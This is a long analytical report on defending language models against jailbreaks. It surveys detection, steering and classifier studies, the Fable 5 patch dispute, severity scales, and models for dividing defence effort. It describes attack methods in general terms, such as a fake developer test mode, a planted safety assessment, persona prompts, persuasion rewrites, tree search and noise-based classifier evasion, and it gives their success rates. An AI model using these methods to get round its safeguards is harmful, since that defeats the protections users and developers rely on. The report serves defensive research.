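The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Ball and colleagues tested whether pushing a model's activations in one direction would stop many kinds of jailbreak. Kirch and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect which prompts would succeed. If every successful jailbreak makes a model less inclined to refuse, pushing the model back towards refusal could stop them all, whatever caused the change. Detection is harder because it requires telling whether a particular prompt has weakened refusal enough,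 and the signs of that may be different for a persona than for a cipher.

Kirch and colleagues' attempt to steer the models fits this explanation. They used their best kind of probe to push activations away from compliance on 100 harmful requests. Average compliance fell from 21.0% to 4.8%, although the requests used no jailbreak technique.

The choice of models may matter too. One famous persona prompt succeeded on 97% of requests against Vicuna 13B, a model in the 2024 study, while the most effective method in the 2025 study succeeded on only 14% against Llama 3.2 3B. Ministral, where the probes carried over best, was also the easiest to break of the 2025 study's five models. Perhaps jailbreaks share a mechanism in weakly defended models, and need different ones once a developer has blocked the easiest. This is a guess based on a handful of small models, but if it is right, defences will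 generalise least well on the best-defended models.

Whether one jailbreak works on several models is a separate question from whether one defence works on several jailbreaks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 prompts, made with 33 techniques, on 20 open-weight models. They collected ten answers to each prompt and measured its strength by the average score a judge model gave them. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly, linked the prompt to those neighbours, and compared the links in the two models:

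similarity = links found in both models / links found in either model

The result is 1 if the models agree about every neighbour and 0 if they agree about none. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other, especially among the larger models. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. The researchers then trained some models to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests. This made the models more similar, and jailbreaks transferred between them more easily.

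The similarity scores came from harmless prompts, so Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not only gaps in their safety training. A developer can therefore learn a lot from jailbreaks of closely related models, including its own previous release. But the study doesn't show that a defence against any one of the 33 techniques would stop the other 32.

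### Detectors and later jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset to test how well a detector trained on old jailbreaks detects later ones. It covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from dated posts on forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 are simulated uses of JailbreakChat prompts, based on users' votes on the site.

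To estimate each day's votes, the researchers interpolated linearly between the counts in 188 archived copies of the site. They ignored each prompt's votes before the day its votes peaked, and treated that day as the prompt's first appearance. They drew ten prompts for each day and gave each one a different harmful request.

The popularity curves are therefore partly modelled. They use real votes, but nobody knows how closely users followed those votes, and the peak-day rule makes each prompt appear suddenly even though it may have been spreading for weeks.

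The researchers trained a small language model as a detector, using only the first month of data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week prevented most of that increase. With the false-alarm rate set at 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the one trained only once.

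The weekly retraining needed no new human labels because the detector labelled each week's prompts itself and learned from those labels. It did as well as a version that learned from correct labels. Piet and colleagues attribute this to the slow pace of change, since most new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones for the current detector to label them correctly. But when the detector started with only one week of human labels and retrained monthly, it caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, practically the same as without retraining, while a version with correct labels caught 99.8%.

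Without retraining, the detector still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the final month, which is encouraging evidence that known jailbreaks predict later ones. But old prompts keep their votes, so the simulation keeps drawing them, and the detector may have seen many of the "later" jailbreaks in its training data. The share it caught among prompts that first appeared after its training ended would be a better measure.

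The detector did far worse on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that weren't in the dataset. Even with weekly retraining, it caught only 14% of the GCG prompts that got a harmful answer, and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. These prompts still contained harmful requests, so the detector seems to have learned to recognize popular jailbreak templates more than harmful requests.

Piet and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't depend on what a prompt looks like. When the model gives a harmful answer, another model cuts the harmful request out of the prompt, and the system tries ten other harmful requests in its place. If the new answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the remaining text is probably a reusable jailbreak. This method caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones. It has a higher false-alarm rate, misses jailbreaks that work for only one request,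 and works only after the model has given a harmful answer, so it is more useful for discovering new techniques than for blocking them.

An analyst who discovers a technique this way may have only one example of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defence can be trained from one example. They chose six attack strategies, including ciphers, gradual escalation and many planted examples of compliance. For each, they took one successful jailbreak, had a language model write 1,000 imitations for other harmful requests, and trained an input filter on the results.

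The filter cut the success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions it hadn't seen. Some alterations were substantial. For instance, the cipher examples used a simple letter shift or numeric character codes, while the altered version used Morse code. In the altered form of gradual escalation, the attacker also encoded every message.

When the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time. Adding the imitations reduced that to 1.3%. The researchers also tested a defence that looked for particular patterns of text. It did well on attacks of the same kind, but its performance dropped much more than the filter's on altered ones, as one would expect if the altered attacks used the same technique with different wording.

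This is the best evidence so far that a technique family can be a practical unit of defence. But every altered attack used a strategy that was already in the filter's training data. Training on five strategies and testing on the sixth would show whether the filter had learned to detect ciphers in particular or just odd prompts in general. Piet and colleagues' results with GCG suggest that the filter might have detected a completely new family less well, although they tested a different detector.

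The approach also relies on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can do serious damage, and that people who know how the defence works may design attacks to evade it.

### DeepSeek's old jailbreak and Anthropic's patch

Some developers don't seem to block even the known techniques. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, the model refused every direct harmful request, but the public jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked every time. *Security Stress Test* puts the effort required at about 15 minutes.

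The jailbreak told the model it was running in an unrestricted test mode for developers. The most widely shared group of forum prompts in 2023 used much the same idea. FAR.AI's testers also invented a user with special authorisation, and separately planted a fake safety assessment at the start of the model's answer. Each of these attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time. If old techniques still work this well, attackers have little reason to develop new ones, so real-world attempts may cluster partly because known techniques are poorly patched.

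DeepSeek could still add filters to its own service. But it also released the model's weights, and it can't patch the copies people have already downloaded.

Anthropic patched Claude Fable 5 under unusual pressure from the US government. It released the model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the government ordered it to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

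Anthropic disputed how serious this was and, at first, whether it was a jailbreak at all. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a "potential" jailbreak that consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The government's side is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details of the security concern and the government had described the jailbreak only verbally.

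In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists fixing simple flaws as a benign use and finding flaws that other models can already find as a low-risk one. It puts exploit development in a high-risk group that the classifiers should block. By these categories, the vulnerabilities in the Amazon finding are a borderline case, but the exploit code looks like the result of a real, though minor, jailbreak. Weaker models could write the same code, which affects how much harm it could do but doesn't change whether the safeguard failed.

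SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, in a separate dispute the week of the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt and Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The episode also led Anthropic to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

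The 99% figure covers only the reported technique. Anthropic gives no figure for similar ones, such as presenting the same work as a different kind of coding task, so the patch might not stop the next variation. The extra false alarms are a hint that it would stop some, because a filter that recognised only Amazon's wording would rarely disrupt an ordinary programmer's work. Blocking a wider range of security work would stop more variations but also disrupt more people's work.

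### Blocking content instead of techniques

Anthropic's patch targeted what the model was doing more than how the researchers had asked for it. The company's main classifiers work similarly. Anthropic generates each one's training data from a "constitution", a set of rules that separates blocked content from allowed content. A filter aimed at content looks for instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, rather than signs of a persona or a cipher, so a new persona shouldn't help an attacker if the answer would contain the same instructions.

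*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the approach, also judged answers by their content. Each forbidden question had a list of topics that a useful answer would cover. A grading model counted an answer as a success if it covered enough of them, regardless of how the attacker had obtained it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic trained a probe on the protected model's activations to reproduce the scores of a larger classifier that judges the prompt and answer together. The researchers set each system in the comparison to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At that setting, the probe was almost as hard to get past as a separate small classifier, and combining the two gave better protection with less compute.

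Kirch and colleagues' probes carried over poorly to new attack methods, but they were built to predict from the prompt whether an attack would work. Anthropic's probe estimates whether the exchange contains harmful material, which probably varies less from one technique to another. But the two studies used very different models and training data, and neither tested both kinds of probe on the same attacks.

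An attacker can get past a content filter by asking for the answer in a cipher the filter can't read. A filter also covers only the subjects its developer has listed. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, don't cover ordinary fraud.

Dangerous requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones, even within a listed subject. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier because the original had blocked too much harmless work. It asked a range of experts for comments, retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Filters that look for jailbreak techniques can avoid some of this problem, because few biologists have any reason to use an encoding such as Morse code.

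### What still gets through

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful requests covering ten broad subjects. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the answer was harmful.

Static versions of well-known techniques, including encodings, split-up requests, DAN-style role-play and fake encyclopedia articles, almost never worked. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Franco didn't run these attacks on Fable 5.1. Even if all 80 successes were on different requests, they would cover only about 1% of the 7,826 requests.

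Yet blocking these techniques didn't protect the models from all other attacks. In one attack, called tree search, a program wrote several versions of a prompt, kept the most promising and revised them in response to the model's answers. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. About half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, so a well-chosen framing may often matter more than repeated revision.

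Franco also had a model rewrite each request once with a persuasion technique, such as an appeal to authority or a hypothetical. This succeeded on 3.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Fable 5, but 7.6% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Some of the gap may come from the attack, because Franco used a newer model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1. Still, a technique that a company has blocked in one release may not stay blocked in the next.

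The results also varied with the subject of the request:

| Subject and attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, tree search | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Cybersecurity, persuasion | 7.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Criminal and economic, tree search | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Criminal and economic, persuasion | 4.9% | 0.5% | 15.7% |

Both attacks failed against Fable 5.1 on cybersecurity requests but succeeded on criminal and economic ones, which include fraud and scams. This pattern fits a defence based on content, because one that relied mainly on recognising persuasion should have stopped persuasion on both subjects. Anthropic says the first Fable model's strongest classifiers were for cybersecurity.

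The study wasn't designed to test those classifiers, and Franco cautions that it doesn't model the full set of safeguards around a deployed product. The low cybersecurity figures could also come from the models' own refusal training. Fable 5's results are harder to interpret because it returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts in the tree-search and persuasion tests combined. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, close to the 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Persuasion still succeeded only 0.7% of the time.

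A determined attacker can also get past a content filter by searching for text that the filter misclassifies. The automated attack Boundary Point Jailbreaking did this with the classifiers on three Claude models.

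## How to divide defence effort when attempts are skewed

If most jailbreak attempts use a few technique families, a company could put the most effort into defending against those families. This would be reasonable if three other things were also true: defending against a family makes it work less often, attackers give up when a safeguard blocks them, and the most common families do the most harm.

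The public evidence suggests that attempts do cluster, although no developer has published the counts that would settle it. There is good evidence that defensive effort makes jailbreaks harder. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers eventually broke every system, but that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack, so Davies credits the gains to engineering investment rather than smarter models.

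But this evidence is more about subjects than technique families. According to Davies, getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Timm and colleagues found similar unevenness when they compared two versions of Grok. Ten of their handmade attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer model was no better or worse. The best evidence on technique families is still Peng and colleagues' filter, which learned from a single example of a technique and stopped most altered versions of it.

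The other two premises, about harm and about attackers giving up, are much weaker.

### The value of one more hour

Suppose people make nᵢ attempts with family i, and each success does harm hᵢ. After the company has spent effort xᵢ on defending against that family, its success rate is sᵢ(xᵢ). The company wants to minimise

n₁h₁s₁(x₁) + n₂h₂s₂(x₂) + n₃h₃s₃(x₃) + …

without going over its budget. If the last hour spent on story frames prevented less harm than another hour on encodings would, the company should move that hour. It has found the best division when no such move helps, which means that the last hour prevents the same amount of harm in every family that gets any effort:

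−nᵢhᵢsᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ

Here sᵢ′ is the slope of the success rate, which is negative because effort lowers the success rate, and λ is the same for all these families. A family gets no effort if the first hour spent on it would prevent less harm than λ.

The rule assumes diminishing returns, but some defences, such as a cipher decoder, may do almost nothing until they are nearly complete. In that case it would be better to finish one defence than to half-build three.

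Even when all successes are equally harmful, effort shouldn't be proportional to frequency. In an invented example, 70 of 100 attempts use a common family, 25 a less common one and 5 a rare one. Every attempt starts with a 50% chance of success, and each unit of effort on a family halves its success rate. The best division of three units is 2.24 for the common family, 0.76 for the less common one and none for the rare one. That reduces the expected number of successes from 50 to about 17.

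With ten units, the best division is about 5.1, 3.6 and 1.3. The most common family still has 70% of the attempts but now gets only 51% of the effort, because the company has already prevented most of that family's successes. Defending the most common family first is therefore good advice for a company that has done very little, but less so as its defences improve.

### When the rare family does more harm

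Now suppose that a success with the rare family does 40 times as much harm as any other success. At equal success rates, its 5 attempts account for 200 of 295 units of expected harm, or 68%. The table compares the best plan for these new harms with the three-unit plan above, which was based on all successes being equally harmful.

| Family | Attempts | Harm per success | Expected harm at first | Effort by frequency | Harm left | Effort by harm | Harm left |
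|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 70 | 1 | 35 | 2.24 | 7.4 | 0.74 | 20.9 |
| Less common | 25 | 1 | 12.5 | 0.76 | 7.4 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Rare | 5 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2.26 | 20.9 |
| Total | 100 | | 147.5 | 3 | 114.8 | 3 | 54.3 |

The frequency plan stops about two thirds of the successful attempts but removes less than a quarter of the harm. The other plan stops fewer successful attempts but removes almost two thirds of the harm. The rare family would account for more than half of the expected harm if it were more than 19 times as harmful, so this problem can arise even when the ratio is below 40.

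Real harms are probably at least this uneven. Most flagged messages in WildChat were sexual, and a single useful answer about a nerve agent could do more harm than all of them.

Attaching harm to a technique family is a little misleading, though, because the request is what makes an answer dangerous. The same story frame can produce an erotic scene or a weapon recipe. The rare family in the example might be more harmful only because the people who use it are skilled and ask for worse things. If so, they could make the same requests using another technique, and it would make more sense to divide the effort by subject, with the strictest defences around weapons and serious hacking. Content-based classifiers roughly allow this.

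### Where blocked attackers go

In the model so far, an attacker who fails goes away. Many real attackers probably do. Some of the novices in *Don't Listen To Me* never found a working jailbreak, and many people who try to jailbreak a chatbot are only curious. But the hackers who claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest did so just after a refusal, and several of the people Anthropic caught moved to another model.

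Suppose the company in the example raises its block rate for the common family from 50% to 90%. Of the 70 attempts, 35 used to succeed and now 7 do, so the company has prevented 28 successes. If half of the 28 newly blocked attackers switch to a family that works half the time, 7 of them succeed and the net gain is 21. If all 28 switch, 14 succeed and the net gain is 14. In general,

net gain = 28 × (1 − q × s)

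where q is the share who switch and s is the success rate of what they switch to. (The 35 attackers whom the old defence already blocked may switch too, but they would have done so anyway.)

This gives each attacker only one more try. If all 28 tried three more times, with an independent 50% chance of success each time, only 3.5 of them on average would still have failed. The gain from defending the head depends heavily on how well the next option works and how many times people will keep trying. A company can increase that gain by making the second-best technique less effective, even if hardly anyone uses it yet.

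Forcing attackers to use a more complicated jailbreak used to help even when the jailbreak succeeded, because the model's answers got worse. The results in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* suggest that this benefit is disappearing as models improve.

An attacker's next option may also be another company's model. If attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures for chemical weapons would mean an attacker needs about 71 tries on average against GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 against Gemini 4 Neon. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026. Those estimates assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

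If all 28 blocked attackers leave for a competitor, the company will count 28 prevented successes in its own logs, even if half of them succeed there. A company that judges its defences by its own traffic will therefore overrate them. It also has less reason to care, because the harm no longer involves its model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement of the same tests, makes this point in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model" (2026). The subtitle exaggerates slightly, since an attacker who settles for a less capable model may get less useful help.

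Companies can limit this kind of switching by sharing what they find. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, and *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. If one member blocks a technique and warns the others, they can block it too, so an attacker gains less by switching to their models. This only works if the other members act on the warning, and it doesn't protect models from developers outside the agreement.

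### An attacker who always picks the best option

A determined attacker might test every family and use whichever one works best. How often other people use each family then makes no difference, and n drops out of the calculation. The company should try to minimise the largest value of

hᵢ × sᵢ(xᵢ)

because that is the damage it can expect from the attacker's best choice. When all successes are equally harmful, the best use of three units is one for each family, which lowers every success rate from 50% to 25%. The frequency plan would achieve nothing at all against this attacker, who could use the undefended rare family and still succeed half the time.

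If the rare family does 40 times the harm, all three units should go to it. That lowers its expected harm per attempt from 20 to 2.5, which is still five times that of the undefended families. The company would have to put more than five units into the rare family before it made sense to put any into the others.

Most companies face both kinds of attacker. People who paste in a famous prompt behave roughly as the first model assumes, while a state-backed group with a month to work behaves more like the second. Those who paste in prompts will make up most of any count of attempts, so a company that plans from its counts will tend to plan for them.

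A defence that works against every family avoids much of this problem. Suppose a shared defence, such as a filter on harmful output, needs two units of effort to halve every family's success rate, while a targeted defence needs one unit to halve a single family's. Three units spent on the shared defence would still reduce the expected harm in the table from 147.5 to about 52, slightly better than the 54.3 from the best family-by-family plan. The company wouldn't need to know which families were common or harmful, and it would also have reduced the success rate of any family an attacker might switch to. Real filters, however, weaken some techniques more than others.

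### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

To use any of these models, a company needs some estimate of harm. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one, and the invented harm of 40 would seem fairly modest.

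The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Output that needs an expert to separate the good answers from the bad scores lower.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
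- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it because the weakness will take a long time to fix, or because the jailbreak produced one very serious result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic says such a result could justify a higher rating even if the technique was narrow or unreliable, so a rare attack that does a lot of damage can still be rated above its minimum.

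Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw then, and we assume no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but the result depends partly on other companies' models, because they are among the available tools. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in a better-defended model is rated less severe, though nobody is any safer. Every developer could then truthfully say that jailbreaks of its own models add little because attackers can use other models.

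*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes similar criteria. It suggests that the US government rate jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth is whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

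0DIN, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, has a formula. As set out in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, it is

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

where BV and BM cover the range of vendors and models affected, RT covers how well the tactic adapts to other subjects, and FD covers how dangerous the output is. A tactic with full marks for everything except danger would score 7 out of 10.

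In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide rating system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft.

| Scale | Criteria about how far people could reuse the jailbreak | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain |
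| CNAS | Universality, diffusion | Depth, unlocks |
| 0DIN | Range of vendors, models and subjects (70% of the score) | Danger of the output (30%) |
| Frontier Model Forum, as Ferreira describes it | Scope, ease of deployment | Capability gain |

The criteria in the middle column concern how widely people could reuse a jailbreak, not how many people do. A famous persona prompt would get the full score for discoverability whether ten people or ten million had used it that month. A company can use the scales to help estimate h, but it still has to get n from its own logs.

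Who does the scoring also matters. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers dispute the severity of what outside testers report, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so the complaint comes from long experience and an interest in the outcome. The dispute over Fable 5 showed how widely a developer and a government can disagree when they have no agreed scale.

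### FAR.AI's rule for common attacks

FAR.AI has turned the case for defending against the most common techniques into a test. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues set out alongside their leaderboard, lists accessible techniques and ways to combine them. A model meets the standard if its developer has deployed reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these attacks can reliably get practical help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons.

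The case for blocking common techniques first doesn't depend on counting attempts, because other developers already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. A company that fails to block these techniques has left a gap it could have closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which FAR.AI broke with an old public jailbreak in *Security Stress Test*, is an extreme case. Any attacker can use the common techniques against a model like that, so there is no point in worrying about the rare ones yet.

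Timm and colleagues write that meeting the standard "does not guarantee a secure model". The standard leaves out some kinds of jailbreak, including all dynamic attacks, and covers only some kinds of harm. For example, none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was universal against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the summer of 2026, but CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for the same model in April, within six hours of starting. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak before FAR.AI ran its tests, but the speed of the discovery suggests that resisting a list of common attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist a skilled team.

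The list also only approximates the most common techniques, because FAR.AI chose ones that people can easily find rather than ones it had counted in real traffic. A developer that trained on the list could pass without getting much better at resisting other techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise the list regularly, which should help.

Most of FAR.AI's advice on defences isn't specific to any one technique. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering inputs and outputs separately, and training the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. They advise using several layers so that one can catch what another misses. They also suggest turning every jailbreak testers find into a reusable template for later tests. A company can therefore use common techniques to test its defences without building a separate defence for each.

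The two models that resisted jailbreaks best came from companies that had worked on layered defences for more than a year. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers to ChatGPT Agent that July. A company that starts now probably can't catch up in a few weeks by patching the ten most popular prompts.

### What software security learned about ranking flaws

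Software companies have faced a similar problem for decades, because they find far more flaws than they can fix at once. For years, many organisations ranked flaws by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research which found that using CVSS alone to choose which flaws to fix was no better than choosing at random. The score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, and attackers never exploit many high-scoring flaws.

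Newer methods are based on what attackers do. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the work of a CVSS-based approach. CISA has since told federal agencies to replace CVSS-driven deadlines with SSVC, a decision framework that takes account of exploitation and context.

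This supports paying attention to frequency. If jailbreaks were like software flaws, a company should rank techniques by how often they appear in its logs and treat severity scores as secondary.

But jailbreak techniques differ from software flaws in ways that weaken the comparison. A software flaw has a name, a location and usually a patch, so everyone can agree on whether it is still there. A technique family has no clear boundaries, and blocking one version may leave the next one working. Attackers can also reword a prompt in seconds, whereas finding another exploitable flaw in a program usually takes longer. Past software attacks are therefore a better guide to next month's attacks than past jailbreaks are to what people will try after a new filter goes live.

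The data also differ. EPSS draws on several security companies that monitor attacks on many organisations' systems. Most attempts to jailbreak a model are visible only to its developer, which finds them using detectors that may miss unfamiliar techniques. A list of "known exploited" jailbreaks would therefore partly be a list of techniques the detectors can already catch.

Waiting for evidence of exploitation is also riskier for some harms than for others. It may be acceptable to fix a web server after the first few break-ins, but with a biological weapon, the first confirmed case could be the disaster the safeguard was meant to prevent.

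Resilient Cyber warns that the same software flaw can be trivial in one organisation and critical in another, and that a single global score hides this. This warning does apply to jailbreaks. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is very different from a jailbreak of a model that can change a company's production systems on its own. The severity h therefore depends on where the model is running, which its developer may not know.

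### False alarms

Every filter also blocks some harmless requests, and it doesn't block fewer of them when the attack it targets is rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts. A common family accounts for 700 of the attempts and a rare one for 10. The company can build a filter for either family that stops 80% of that family's attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests.

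Both filters would block about 1,000 harmless requests. The first would stop 560 jailbreak attempts, with fewer than two false alarms for each attempt stopped. The second would stop 8, with about 125 false alarms for each. Ten filters for ten rare families could block nearly 10,000 harmless requests if they made different mistakes. This is one of the better arguments for concentrating on the most common families, and it applies even if every technique is equally dangerous.

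However, the false-alarm rate varies between techniques. Morse code attacks are rare, but a company can block them with few false alarms because hardly anyone else writes to a chatbot in Morse code. Pretexts are common, but they are hard to block without also blocking real security testers and students, who say the same things. A company that divided its effort by frequency alone might put its strictest filter where it would annoy the most customers.

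Fable 5's safeguards also block some legitimate work. Anthropic classes debugging, secure coding and taking malware apart to study it as benign, but accepts that its classifiers will sometimes block them. It also blocks penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, until it has a better way to tell who is asking. A Resilient Cyber writer who asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks was switched to an older model.

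Some of these people will switch to a model with weaker safeguards, so false alarms also drive away users the company wanted to keep. Checking who users are can reduce the problem. For example, the company could give verified security testers a looser filter, which would let it use a stricter one for everyone else.

Companies will probably neglect these downsides if nobody measures them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rates how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. Publishing these results should make it harder for a developer to look safe by refusing too much, though the new test again leaves out rare techniques.

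### Keeping something back for rare jailbreaks

The past frequency of a universal jailbreak is a poor guide to how much it could matter, because anyone can copy it once it is public. It may go from almost none of the attempts to most of them within a month.

The odds of a successful jailbreak can change quickly when new methods appear, and an estimate based on old methods can't allow for them. In January 2026, Anthropic's testers made about 198,000 attempts against a new defence over more than 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak, CNAS reports. Taken at face value, that would put the chance of finding one at no more than about 1.5 in 100,000 per attempt. In February, the UK AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which adds random noise to harmful prompts until some get through, then uses the share that do as a score to improve the attack. The six-hour jailbreak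 of GPT-5.5 followed two months later. That was a different company's model, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result.

No list of blocked techniques can be complete. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining prompts are to find, so it is no reason to stop making them harder to find. It does mean a company should plan for what happens after a jailbreak works.

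Monitoring is the most useful part of that plan because it can catch attackers by what they are trying to do over days or weeks, even when the technique is new. It can also replace the guesses for q and s in the models above with measured values. When a company blocks a popular technique, it could follow the affected accounts for a month and record how many stop, how many try something else and how often that works. This would undercount switching because it would miss people who move to a new account or another company.

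Some of the remaining effort belongs outside the model. CNAS suggests that the response to a serious jailbreak could be a patch, identity checks or, in the worst case, cutting off public access. If the jailbreak helps with hacking, the government could also strengthen the systems that attackers are likely to target. That protects a hospital or a power company regardless of which technique or model the attacker used.

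There is no good basis yet for reserving a particular share of the budget for rare attacks, but the order of work is easier to justify. A company should first block the well-known techniques that it can stop with little effort and few false alarms, because other defences are nearly pointless while those techniques still work. After that, another hour on the same techniques will usually prevent less harm than an hour spent on the most dangerous subjects, on watching for attackers who switch techniques, or on preparing to respond to a universal jailbreak.
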